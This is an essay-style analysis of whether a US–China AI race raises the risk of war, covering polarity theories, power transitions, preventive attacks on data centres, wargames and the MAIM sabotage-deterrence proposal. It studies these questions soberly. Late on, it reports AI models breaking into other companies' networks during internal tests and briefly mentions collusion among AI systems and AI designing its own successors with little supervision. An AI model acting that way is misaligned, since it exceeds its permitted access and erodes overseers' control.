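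Two powers also know that the danger comes from each other, so each watches the other and responds quickly to any move. An aggressor facing several powers can hope that they will fail to unite. Waltz accepts that two powers will often overreact to each other, but he considers this the lesser evil. Overreaction at worst wastes money on arms and perhaps causes limited wars, while miscalculation among many powers can lead to a general war.

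On this reasoning, a contest between the United States and China over AI would be tense but manageable. But AI weakens several parts of the argument:

- **Watching the rival.** Rendall and colleagues point out that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a hidden cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Two powers can miscalculate too if they cannot see what matters.
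- **Economic separation.** Waltz thought that two very large powers would need little from each other and so have less to quarrel about. Today a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose status Washington and Beijing dispute.
- **Cheap overreaction.** In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. An overreaction like that could be worse than a limited war.

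In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), Deutsch and Singer argued the opposite, that wars should become rarer and less intense as the number of powers rises. They gave two reasons. When states have many relationships, an opponent on one issue is a partner on another. Governments also have limited attention, and a spiral of hostility requires each side to concentrate on the other, which is harder when there are several rivals to watch.

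N powers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs that could quarrel. If each power divides its attention equally among its rivals, each rival gets 1/(N − 1) of it.

| Great powers | Pairs that could quarrel | Attention each gives to each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 8 | 28 | 14% |

Suppose each government divides its attention equally among the other powers, and a rivalry becomes dangerous only when it takes up 30 per cent of a government's attention. Rivalries among two or three powers could reach that level, but among five powers each rival would get only 25 per cent. The assumption of equal division is the weak point, because a state that seemed close to superintelligence would attract far more than its share of attention. The other powers might then behave much as two blocs would. More powers also means more pairs that could quarrel.

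Deutsch and Singer did not think a world of many powers would last forever, because the strong gradually absorb the weak. They cited the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They hoped that having more powers would allow time to find a better basis for peace. They also noted that their argument left out any radical change in the effectiveness of weapons, and many people expect AI to bring such a change.

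Wayman argues in *Bipolarity and War* that both sides of this debate could be right, because they were discussing different things. Waltz wrote about how power is distributed, while Deutsch and Singer's argument about partners and opponents concerns how tightly states cluster into hostile blocs. Two superpowers can exist in a world with many neutral countries, and several equal powers can form two armed camps, as they did in the Second World War.

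Wayman tested this on the major powers from 1815 to 1965, taking measurements about every five years and counting the wars that began in the next five. He called a period bipolar if the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' total capabilities. Periods when power was more evenly spread made up 34 per cent of the years and had 27 per cent of the wars, so wars were slightly rarer when there were many powers. But three-quarters of the wars in those periods were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of the wars in bipolar periods were small. In the twentieth century, major powers fought more after their alliances hardened into blocs, whereas in the nineteenth century they fought more after blocs loosened.

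The finding about size supports Waltz, and large wars matter most for catastrophic risk. But the finding depends heavily on two wars and on a generous definition of bipolarity. About 100 of the 150 years count as bipolar, and only 20 of those are from the Cold War. If the twentieth-century pattern of blocs holds, forcing countries to choose between an American and a Chinese AI system could be dangerous even with the same number of great powers, because it would remove the neutral states that can carry messages and offer to mediate.

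Supporters of bipolarity rely most on the long peace after 1945, when the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. But the two countries became superpowers and acquired nuclear weapons at almost the same time, so we cannot tell from this one case which kept the peace. Waltz himself doubted that bipolarity alone was responsible. He also credited nuclear weapons, for the same reason Fearon trusts them: an attacker would have to be certain of success.

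Events since 1991 favour the nuclear explanation. Bipolarity ended, nuclear weapons remained, and the great powers still did not go to war with one another, although American superiority might also explain that. Earlier pairs of rivals are little help because scholars disagree about how to classify them. Wayman, for example, treats the war between Athens and Sparta as multipolar because each relied on its allies for security, even though they look like two dominant powers. If nuclear weapons were the main reason for peace between the great powers, the number of AI powers matters less than whether AI leaves their nuclear deterrents intact.

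### One superior power

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American superiority after the Soviet collapse was durable and peaceful, although many scholars expected other states to balance against the United States. No other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against it, so none would try. The United States could also calm disputes among other states, since whichever side it took would win. Weaker states would lose less by joining the leader than by opposing it. Wohlforth thought the main threat to this order was that the United States might withdraw from world affairs.

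In AI, this argument favours a wide lead that everyone can see, because followers would give up the race and the leader could be careful without risking its lead. It also suggests that helping followers catch up would revive the competition the lead had ended.

Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, agrees that having one dominant power rules out war between great powers, but argues that it makes other kinds of war more likely. When there are two or more great powers, a small state threatened by one can seek protection from another. When there is only one, the small state has no protector, and it may try to arm itself because it cannot be sure what the dominant power intends. The dominant power may then attack to stop it from arming. If the dominant power withdraws instead, the remaining states may fight among themselves.

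Monteiro compared the three kinds of order using a standard database of wars between states. A "great-power year" is one year for one great power, so a calendar year with six great powers counts as six great-power years. The last two rows of the table show Monteiro's figures recalculated by calendar year.

| | Several powers, 1816–1945 | Two powers, 1946–1989 | One power, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
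| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Share of them spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Average number of great powers at war in a year | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Wars involving a great power, per decade | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The 59 per cent figure measures how often a typical great power fights. On this measure, a world with one great power looks by far the most warlike, but the figure for that world is based on a single country. Counted by calendar year, war was most frequent in the world with several great powers and least frequent in the world with two. Monteiro says that 22 years dominated by one country are too few for a proper test. The four wars of that period, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, were also much smaller than the world wars. Monteiro shows that a unipolar world is not peaceful, but his evidence does not refute Wohlforth's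 claim that it avoids the largest wars.

Neither theory describes AI dominance. Monteiro's unipolar world still contains other states that can deter the leader, and the article gives the eight nuclear powers besides the United States as examples. If the leader could control every other state's foreign policy, Monteiro would call it a hegemon and the theory would no longer apply. The years after 1990 are therefore evidence about a wide lead short of dominance. They cannot show how a dominant power would treat those it ruled, so they are little help in judging the risk of tyranny.

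Keeping a lead may also require restraint. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro argues that the United States can preserve its military superiority only if it stays engaged in the world and accommodates the economic growth of its competitors, above all China. If AI became the main source of growth, it would be difficult to accommodate competitors' growth while also containing them.

### When a challenger draws level

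Power transition theory, developed by the political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Robert Gilpin, also holds that clear superiority keeps the peace. The strongest state shapes the international order to suit itself. Weaker states may resent this, but they cannot win a war to change it. War becomes more likely when a dissatisfied challenger grows almost as strong as the leader and has a real chance of winning. Gilpin argues that challengers keep catching up because the leader's military and economic methods spread to other states while the cost of maintaining its position rises. A leader that expects to be overtaken may also strike first, because the challenger cannot credibly promise restraint once it is stronger.

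For AI, the theory predicts the greatest danger when the second-placed state nears the first, because a state that has almost caught up may demand a larger share of influence, while one that is years behind has little reason to fight. Fast progress could shorten the warning time, since one breakthrough might turn a distant follower into an equal.

The best-known evidence comes from Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017). Allison examined 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war. Critics, including the political scientist Steve Chan, object to how Allison chose the cases. Historians pay most attention to rivalries that became serious, so a list drawn from famous rivalries will probably contain too many wars. If Allison had overlooked ten peaceful transitions, the share ending in war would fall from 75 per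 cent to 46 per cent. Scholars also disagree over which state was rising in some cases and whether its rise caused the war.

None of the 12 wars was between two nuclear powers, and the US-Soviet rivalry is one of the four peaceful cases. The list therefore gives no usable probability of war between the United States and China. It does support a weaker but still worrying claim, that several challengers and leaders failed to adjust peacefully.

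Organski's power transition theory and balance-of-power theory have conflicting implications for how to treat a leading state. Suppose one state has an AI capability of 100 and its rival has 60. Sabotage that cut the leader to 70 would raise the rival from 60 per cent of the leader's capability to 86 per cent. On balance-of-power reasoning, this would make the world safer, because neither state could subdue the other. Power transition theory implies that it would move both states into the range where war is most likely. If containment instead kept the rival at 60 while the leader grew to 150, the rival would have 40 per cent of the leader's capability. War between them might be less likely, but the leader would be closer to dominance.

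Both theories could be correct, since one concerns whether states keep their independence and the other whether they fight. Preventing dominance might therefore reduce the risk of tyranny but raise the risk of war. Which effect is larger depends partly on how long the two sides remain nearly equal. If near-equality adds a 1 per cent risk of war each year, the added risk is about 3 per cent over three years and about 26 per cent over thirty. If AI models are easy to copy, near-equality could last, because a leader would have trouble keeping a large lead.

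The theory also allows for a peaceful transition if the challenger is satisfied with the existing order. The United States overtook Britain without a war between them, another of Allison's peaceful cases. A settlement that gave a rising AI power a share of the benefits could therefore lower the risk without changing who was ahead. Sabotage would probably raise the risk by giving its target a new grievance just as the two sides became more equal.

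### Counting companies and counting states

All these theories count states, but companies build the most capable AI. The field looks multipolar if we count the three American companies at the frontier, but counting governments leaves the United States as the one leader, with China some distance behind. Rendall and colleagues cite a much larger count, a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The survey counted projects by their aims, and most had no prospect of reaching the frontier.

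Which actors to count depends on the danger. For war between great powers, they are states, because states have the armies and nuclear weapons. For loss of control of AI, they are the developers able to build a dangerous system, since the least cautious of them could cause a disaster for everyone. For a seizure of power at home, they are the independent organisations that a faction would have to control.

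A policy can change the number of frontier AI developers without changing the number of great powers. For example, the US government could merge its three leading developers into one national project. That would end competition between the companies, but a faction would then need to capture only one organisation. China might also see the merger as a bid for dominance and speed up its own AI development.

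Unlike states, the companies also operate under a government that can impose safety rules, enforce contracts and punish sabotage. Several developers in one country could therefore compete without the dangers that Waltz saw among several armed states, if the government is willing and able to regulate them. The theories apply more directly to the United States and China because no such authority stands above them.

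Some writers on AI safety think that a world with several leading AI developers is underrated. A single project might not be as careful and well governed as its supporters often imagine. It could make a mistake that nobody outside could correct. It could also fall under a dictator's control, a danger that Rendall and colleagues raise about an American monopoly. Several developers would give people more than one chance to get the technology right. Their systems could check one another's work, and systems of different designs would be less likely to collude.

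The opposing case is that having more developers also makes a failure more likely. Competitors have less time for safety research and more reason to keep secrets, and an agreement among many is harder to reach and enforce. Suppose three developers each have a 70 per cent chance of building a system that does what people want, and their results are independent. Compared with a single project, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 70 to 97 per cent, but the chance that at least one fails rises from 30 to 66 per cent.

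Which figure matters more depends on whether good systems can stop a bad one. If defence is easy, one or two trustworthy systems could protect everyone, so having several developers is an advantage. If attack is much easier than defence, a single failure could cause a catastrophe. The developers' independence also matters, because companies that use similar methods and copy one another's models may all make the same mistake. The world would then have the disadvantages of competition and little of the protection that several developers could offer. If intelligence recursion lets one developer pull far ahead, the others may not be able to restrain it for long.

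## Why fear of a rival's lead can cause an attack

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If both governments agreed on their odds of winning, they could divide the prize accordingly and keep what the war would have destroyed. Suppose each of two states has an even chance of winning and would lose a tenth of the prize's value by fighting. War is then worth 40 per cent of the prize to each, so both should prefer any division that gives each side between 40 and 60 per cent. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway.

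Fearon gave two main reasons why states might miss such a bargain. First, each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. Second, both sides may know everything that matters and still fail to agree, because the side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep the bargain. This commitment problem can make a rival's expected lead in AI a reason to attack now.

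### Why a promise may not be enough

Imagine a prize worth 1 in every period, such as control over a region's trade. A declining state values each period at 0.9 of the one before, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If it fights today, it wins the prize for good with probability 0.5, but the damage costs it 0.1 in every period from then on. With p for the chance of winning, c for the cost and δ for the value of the next period, fighting now is worth

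(p − c) / (1 − δ) = (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 4.

Now suppose that from the next period on, the state's chance of winning will be only 0.1. It would then gain no more from a war than it would lose by fighting, so it could no longer threaten one, and its rival would have no reason to give it anything. If it keeps the peace, the state would get at most the whole prize today and nothing afterwards. That is worth 1, which is less than it can expect from fighting now. Its rival would promise it a fair share of the future to avoid the war, but both know that the rival could break the promise without penalty.

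If the state's chance of winning will fall only to 0.48, it can still threaten a war worth 3.8 in the next period, and its rival will have to keep offering it that much. Peace can then give the state up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 4.42, which is more than the 4 it would get from fighting now, so a bargain exists.

| Chance of winning from the next period on | Most that peace can give | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
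| 0.48 | 4.42 | Bargain |
| 0.45 | 4.15 | Bargain |
| 0.43 | 3.97 | War |
| 0.30 | 2.80 | War |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | War |

The outcome changes at about 0.43, so in this example losing seven percentage points in one period is enough to cause a war. A much larger loss need not cause one if it comes slowly. If the fall from 0.5 to 0.1 takes seven periods, the state loses less than six points at a time, and its rival can offer enough in each period to make waiting worthwhile. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argued that the same mechanism underlies several causes of war that scholars had treated separately. In each, power shifts so far and so fast that concessions today cannot make up for what the declining side will lose.

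A "period" here is roughly the time two governments need to strike a new bargain. Trade and arms talks often take years. If intelligence recursion multiplied one side's capability within months, most of the shift could happen before the two sides could renegotiate. Slow progress would give them more chances to adjust, so Mazarr's expectation of many small steps bears on the risk of war as well as on dominance.

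AI also complicates concessions. A leader could reassure its rival by giving up chips or slowing its research, but its future strength depends on chips and research. Each concession would weaken the leader in every later negotiation, and it might come to fear the rival instead.

### Why the stronger state may be the likelier attacker

Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the state that starts a major war is usually one that has great military strength but expects a deep and unavoidable decline. A rising state has good reason to wait until it is stronger. Copeland's leading example is Germany in 1914, which had a formidable army but feared that Russia, with its larger population and growing industry, would soon overtake it. Copeland also thought that the number of great powers matters. When there are several, a declining state must be much stronger than any other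 before it will risk fighting them all, but when there are only two, it might attack even if it is merely equal to its rival.

Historians still dispute whether Germany's leaders wanted a general war in 1914, so the case supports Copeland's argument less than he suggests. But the worked example also implies that stronger states are more easily provoked. A state with a 0.8 chance of winning today values war at 7. If its chance will fall to 0.5, peace is worth at most 4.6 to it, so it attacks. A state with only a 0.2 chance today has less to gain from fighting and values war at 1. Even if its chance will fall to zero, its rival can match the value of war by giving it the whole prize for one period.

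Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion about AGI. They asked what would follow politically if rapid progress continued, and took no position on whether it would. Their framework has four variables:

- **The expected shift in power.** A large and fast shift creates more pressure to attack than a small or gradual one.
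- **How well prevention would work.** An attack is more tempting if it would stop the rival's programme than if it would only delay it.
- **What prevention would cost.** This includes the rival's retaliation.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A government may accept a rival's rise if it expects to live with the result, but not if it expects a later war or ruinous demands.

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios in which these pressures could lead to military action. They judged the probability of war to be low, but thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. RAND later published a version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that keeps both conclusions. According to a passage quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, pressure is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive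 growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first.

These are judgements drawn from a framework, not measured frequencies, and "low" could mean anything from one in a thousand to one in twenty. The comparison between the two kinds of attack is easier to defend. A state with AGI would know that the technology worked and roughly how much it was worth, and it would be attacking a weaker opponent, perhaps with better intelligence about what to hit. A state without AGI would have to attack a stronger opponent because of an advantage it could not yet measure.

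The finding supports both sides of the argument about preventing dominance. If a monopolist would be tempted to attack whoever was about to catch up, a monopoly does not bring a stable peace, and preventing one from forming would remove that temptation. But the monopolist's attack would also be an attempt to prevent dominance, probably justified by the fear that the follower was seeking it. Prevention is therefore riskier when the leader does it, and that risk counts towards W.

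Keeping several developers level before anyone has AGI creates no monopoly to defend, but helping followers catch up afterwards weakens the monopolist's position, which might lead it to attack. The finding is also a problem for MAIM, which depends on followers being willing to act against a leader, although covert sabotage would take less courage than a military attack.

### How far officials contemplate an attack

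These pressures depend on what leaders expect, so officials' beliefs matter. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces three ideas that became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Together, these are almost exactly the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because leaders who understand how powerful AI may become can prepare for it but may also be more likely to attack.

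Stokes's report for CNAS shows how openly Washington's policy community now discusses intervention. It divides the future into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it alone, and both have it. Besides the exercise on stopping China, the report recommends that the United States find ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, because a government would need this information to know which phase it was in.

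Stokes considers options ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and conventional strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including strikes before China had finished building it. Stokes has also said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such measures. Planners would have to choose targets and weapons, and judge whether a strike would lead to general war.

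Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the suggestion that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama*, a French news report from Developpez.com. Rehearsing such strikes might well persuade officials not to attempt them, but it could also leave a government with a prepared target list, which would make an attack easier to order in a crisis.

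William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking Chinese data centres because of their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness". The Chinese news portal China.com ran the story under a headline that began "Reckless in the extreme" and described an American think tank as proposing military strikes. The headline overstated the recommendation, since Stokes had asked the government only to study and rehearse intervention. Chinese readers saw it shortly before the two countries' leaders were due to discuss AI in Washington.

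All this is evidence of debate rather than policy. Stokes worked in the Obama administration but now writes from outside government. A think tank is recommending a first exercise, which suggests that no detailed public plans exist. Secret plans may exist, but a published report cannot show whether they do.

### What players do in exercises

Exercises also offer evidence, because they put people in a crisis that no government has yet faced. In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the future of AI, typically four teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) summarises what the game's developers learned from the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative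 AI, and the developers have grown more concerned about this over time. The facilitators also observed that disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

In the game, the followers attack, whereas Burdette and Demelash expect more danger from a leader defending its monopoly. The game's design may explain some of the difference. Players know that transformative AI is coming because the game is about it, so they do not share the doubts that might hold back a real government. They also face no real harm if an attack leads to nuclear war. The game shows that people readily see the case for attacking a leader, but it cannot show how often a real government would act on it.

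RAND's Day After AGI exercises use a more realistic setting. Participants act as senior American officials advising on an urgent crisis, with someone playing the national security adviser. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on six runs of a scenario named Two Moonshots, in which China announces a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within 12 months, while an American company says that it has already succeeded and asks Washington for immediate support. RAND's Girven writes that even experienced policymakers struggled with the mix of technical and geopolitical uncertainty.

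That difficulty arises even though, in the scenario, China announces its goal and deadline, so nobody has to work out from satellite images and electricity bills whether a race has begun. In a real contest, officials would first have to agree that there was a crisis.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another scenario in the series, Robot Insurgency, in which players again acted as the president's most senior security advisers. Ten runs across two scenarios are enough to reveal confusions that planners had missed, but far too few to estimate the chance of an attack. Players represented Washington in both scenarios, so the results provide little evidence about Beijing.

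The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried to fill that gap with AI. Its *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise with members of two House of Representatives committees, set in a scenario that began in the summer of 2027. A bipartisan group played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China's. Such an agent may imitate China's past hacking well, but it has much less evidence of how China would decide whether to attack a rival's AGI project or how to respond to an attack on its own, because China has never faced either decision.

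### What holds an attacker back

The United States and China can each retaliate with nuclear weapons, so an attacker would suffer far more harm than the 0.1 assumed in the worked example. A government may also doubt that its rival is about to pull ahead. The example can include both restraints. Suppose the state still has an even chance of winning today, but thinks that in the next period its chance will either fall to 0.1 or stay the same. The table shows how likely the state must think the fall is before no peaceful offer can satisfy it.

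| Cost of war per period | Value of fighting now | Probability of collapse above which it fights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 44% |
| 0.4 | 1 | Never |

A government that expects little harm from a war might attack even if it is 80 per cent sure its rival will fail to build superintelligence. If it expects enough harm, attacking is not justified even when it is certain the rival will succeed. Between nuclear powers, the harm that retaliation would cause is therefore a better safeguard than scepticism about superintelligence, which a single impressive demonstration could remove.

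However, the example assumes that the worst outcome of waiting is getting nothing, and leaders might think subjugation much worse than that. Suppose subjugation is worth −0.5 to the state per period, whether it follows a lost war or waiting, and war itself subtracts 0.45 per period. Fighting is now worth (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.45) / 0.1 = −2. The best peace gives the state the whole prize today and subjugation ever after, which is worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.1 = −3.5. War is therefore the less bad choice, and it remains so until the loss from war exceeds 0.6 per period.

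In the RAND paper that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash describe the same two beliefs that together might lead leaders to gamble on an attack: that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and that force could prevent this without escalating to a general war. Leaders would need to hold both. A state with a secure nuclear deterrent has reason to reject the first, and a state facing a nuclear-armed rival has reason to reject the second. If AI made either deterrent look unreliable, leaders would have less reason to hold back.

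An attack also has to work. Data centres are easy to damage. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that on 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States, Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, causing structural damage and power cuts. But Iran was already at war, and those data centres were in small countries without nuclear weapons. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that most American and Chinese data centres will be on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Even after a strike on them, the victim would still have its researchers, its methods and any copies of its models stored elsewhere. The strike might set the victim back a year, and it might also end any hope of an agreement.

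Burdette and Demelash want to make attack even less tempting by spreading computing across hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that no single site is vital. This would reduce the danger of war, but it would also make it harder to stop a developer that really was close to dominance. Its effect on total risk therefore depends on how likely dominance is.

Finally, an attacker needs to know when to act. Striking too early risks a war over a project that might have failed by itself, while striking too late means facing a rival that already has the new weapons. CNAS warns that its four phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which compares the AGI race with past power shifts and nuclear proliferation, finds that such uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially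 strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot judge how large or near the danger is.

Whether a government that fears a rival's lead attacks or waits probably depends on what it thinks it will learn by waiting. If it expects better evidence while an attack is still possible, it has reason to wait. If it expects the rival's project to soon be too well hidden or too powerful to stop, it may attack on poor evidence, so hiding a project to prevent an attack can make one more likely.

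The nature of AGI could also weaken the motive to attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest as a series of games between rivals. When the models include accumulating dangers, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intend, those dangers can create conditions for cooperation. A rival that expects its own success to harm it is less frightening as a future dominant power but more frightening as a source of accidents, and some governments might want to attack it for that reason instead.

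Together, these restraints are reasons to think a deliberate attack between nuclear powers is unlikely. They are weaker against covert sabotage, which an attacker may expect to bring few consequences, and weaker still if leaders misread what the other side is doing.

### Misreading a rival

Kreps argues in her chapter of Kreps et al. that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are or what they intend. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly faced crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Governments cannot easily see into the data, code and private computing clusters where their rivals make progress. Companies also make many of the important decisions, and a government may mistake a commercial move for a strategic one.

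Kreps concludes that faster progress could be safer, provided the main governments can follow it through published test results, the scale of training and similar signs. She also expects AGI, once it exists, to help by letting leaders simulate how an opponent would interpret a blockade or a threat. She forecast that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so the uncertain period she wanted to shorten was long.

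Shortening the period of uncertainty reduces the total risk of war only if hurrying doesn't raise the yearly risk too much. If uncertainty creates a 1 per cent risk of war each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent over twenty years and about 5 per cent over five. But if hurrying raised the yearly risk to 4 per cent, the total risk over five years would be about the same as over twenty years at 1 per cent.

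There are two reasons to expect such a rise. First, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that competition leads developers to cut corners on safety and security. He notes that developers used to hold back some models for many months, while system cards now typically describe external tests lasting days or weeks. Second, there is the commitment problem. Fast progress shortens the uncertain period but packs the shift in power into fewer rounds of bargaining. Kreps's remedy addresses wars that start because governments lack information, but two perfectly informed governments could still fight over a shift that was too large and too fast, and greater speed makes such a shift more likely.

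Transparency, the other half of her proposal, is more promising but hard to obtain. As she acknowledges, a state that reveals its progress while its rival conceals its own may put itself at a disadvantage. Better information also reassures a government only if the news is good. A government that learns its rival is about to pull ahead now knows when it would have to act, which it did not know before.

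Even the builders of an AI system may not know what it can do. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems, and says one reason they might fail to agree is that AI capabilities are hard to measure. Two governments judging each other's systems face the same difficulty.

An incident in 2026 shows how a mistake could look like a hostile act. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a large language model to produce an intelligence report that spring. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle's title is a strong claim, since boarding the ship would not necessarily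 have led to war. The case is still worrying for anyone who thinks governments will demand strong evidence before a preventive attack, because a false report was enough to start preparations for using force against a nuclear power's ship.

In the other incidents, which Biddle notes were disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies' models unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. Anthropic traced its own cases to a misconfiguration that had connected the tests to the internet, so nobody had ordered an attack on the victims. If such a model had entered a Chinese AI laboratory's network, the Chinese government would have found an American system inside a strategic project, with no quick way to tell whether it was an accident or sabotage. A US denial would have done little to reassure it, because a real saboteur would also deny responsibility.

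Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, identifies a related problem for deterrence. A missile strike is obvious, but a government may be unable to prove who carried out a cyberattack or an act of sabotage, and so may not know whom to punish. Accidental intrusions add to the problem because a government may know who was responsible but not whether the act was intended. A direct line between the American and Chinese governments would help, and CNAS notes that their leaders told their representatives in May 2026 to set up a channel for further talks on AI. During a crisis, each side would probably need to check the other's explanation before believing it, for example against shared records of what the AI system had done.

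## Whether a threat of sabotage deters a bid for dominance

A government unwilling to start a war over a rival's AI project might still sabotage it quietly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope the threat of such sabotage can create stability. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), every power would know that its rivals would sabotage any bid for dominance, so none would make one. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

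### Five premises

The case for MAIM can be set out as five premises:

1. Superintelligence in one state's hands threatens every other state. If its developers keep control of it, they can dominate the rest, and if they lose control, everyone is in danger.
2. Rival governments will understand this in time to act.
3. They can see the project, because frontier AI needs huge data centres and most developers guard their secrets poorly.
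4. They can disable it, by means that range from covert interference to physical attack.
5. The leader, knowing all this, will hold back.

Rivals who doubt that AI can bring dominance still have a reason to act, because a state could lose control of the AI it develops. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that even a state's allies would have grounds for alarm if that state let AI systems design their own successors with little supervision.

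The second premise is less secure. Rendall and colleagues suggest that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American national security analysts already know the arguments and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. But even if analysts understand the danger, their leaders may still be unwilling to risk a confrontation over it.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, put rough probabilities on a shorter version of the argument ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, took the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gave these estimates:

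- a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- if so, a 60 per cent chance that China's sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months
- if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war

Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM restrains the United States. The same figures give a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, leading to a continued race or a wider conflict. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that the willingness to carry out sabotage that MAIM needs also adds to W, the risk that prevention creates.

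### The description and the proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes relations between the leading powers, because AI projects are vulnerable to spying and sabotage. They also propose ways to make the arrangement more stable, but deny that they advocate attacks.

The first claim fits the present poorly. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for intelligence recursion, which MAIM is supposed to deter. Companies would be unlikely to publicize this plan if they expected foreign governments to sabotage it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), written by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks why states are not already using threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop AI progress. They may think the danger is still distant. Some sabotage may be happening in secret, but a threat cannot deter people who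 don't know about it. MAIM is more plausible as a forecast of what governments would do once a bid for dominance looked close.

The proposal has several parts:

- **An escalation ladder.** Rivals would start with covert interference and move to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI facilities, then hostilities that reach beyond AI. Each step would give the target a chance to back down.
- **Red lines.** Governments would say which activities they would not tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example is intelligence recursion.
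- **Remote data centres.** Developers would build away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- **Inspection.** Outsiders would check what a data centre was doing, to avoid attacks on one that merely ran consumer services.
- **Limits on protection.** States would not harden their AI projects so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a breakout.

Agreeing to stay vulnerable to a rival has a precedent. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, which kept each of them vulnerable to the other. For AI, though, vulnerability carries risks that it did not carry for missiles. Delaney notes that a government that wanted MAIM to succeed might choose not to give its AI developers the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor their work and would not need to use missiles. The same security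 gaps would help anyone who wanted to steal the models, including criminals and terrorists.

### Striking back and striking first

In a nuclear standoff, neither side needs to attack in order to be safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this with a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's whole arsenal, D the harm from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of the strike. Attacking pays only if the attacker gains more than

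(I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

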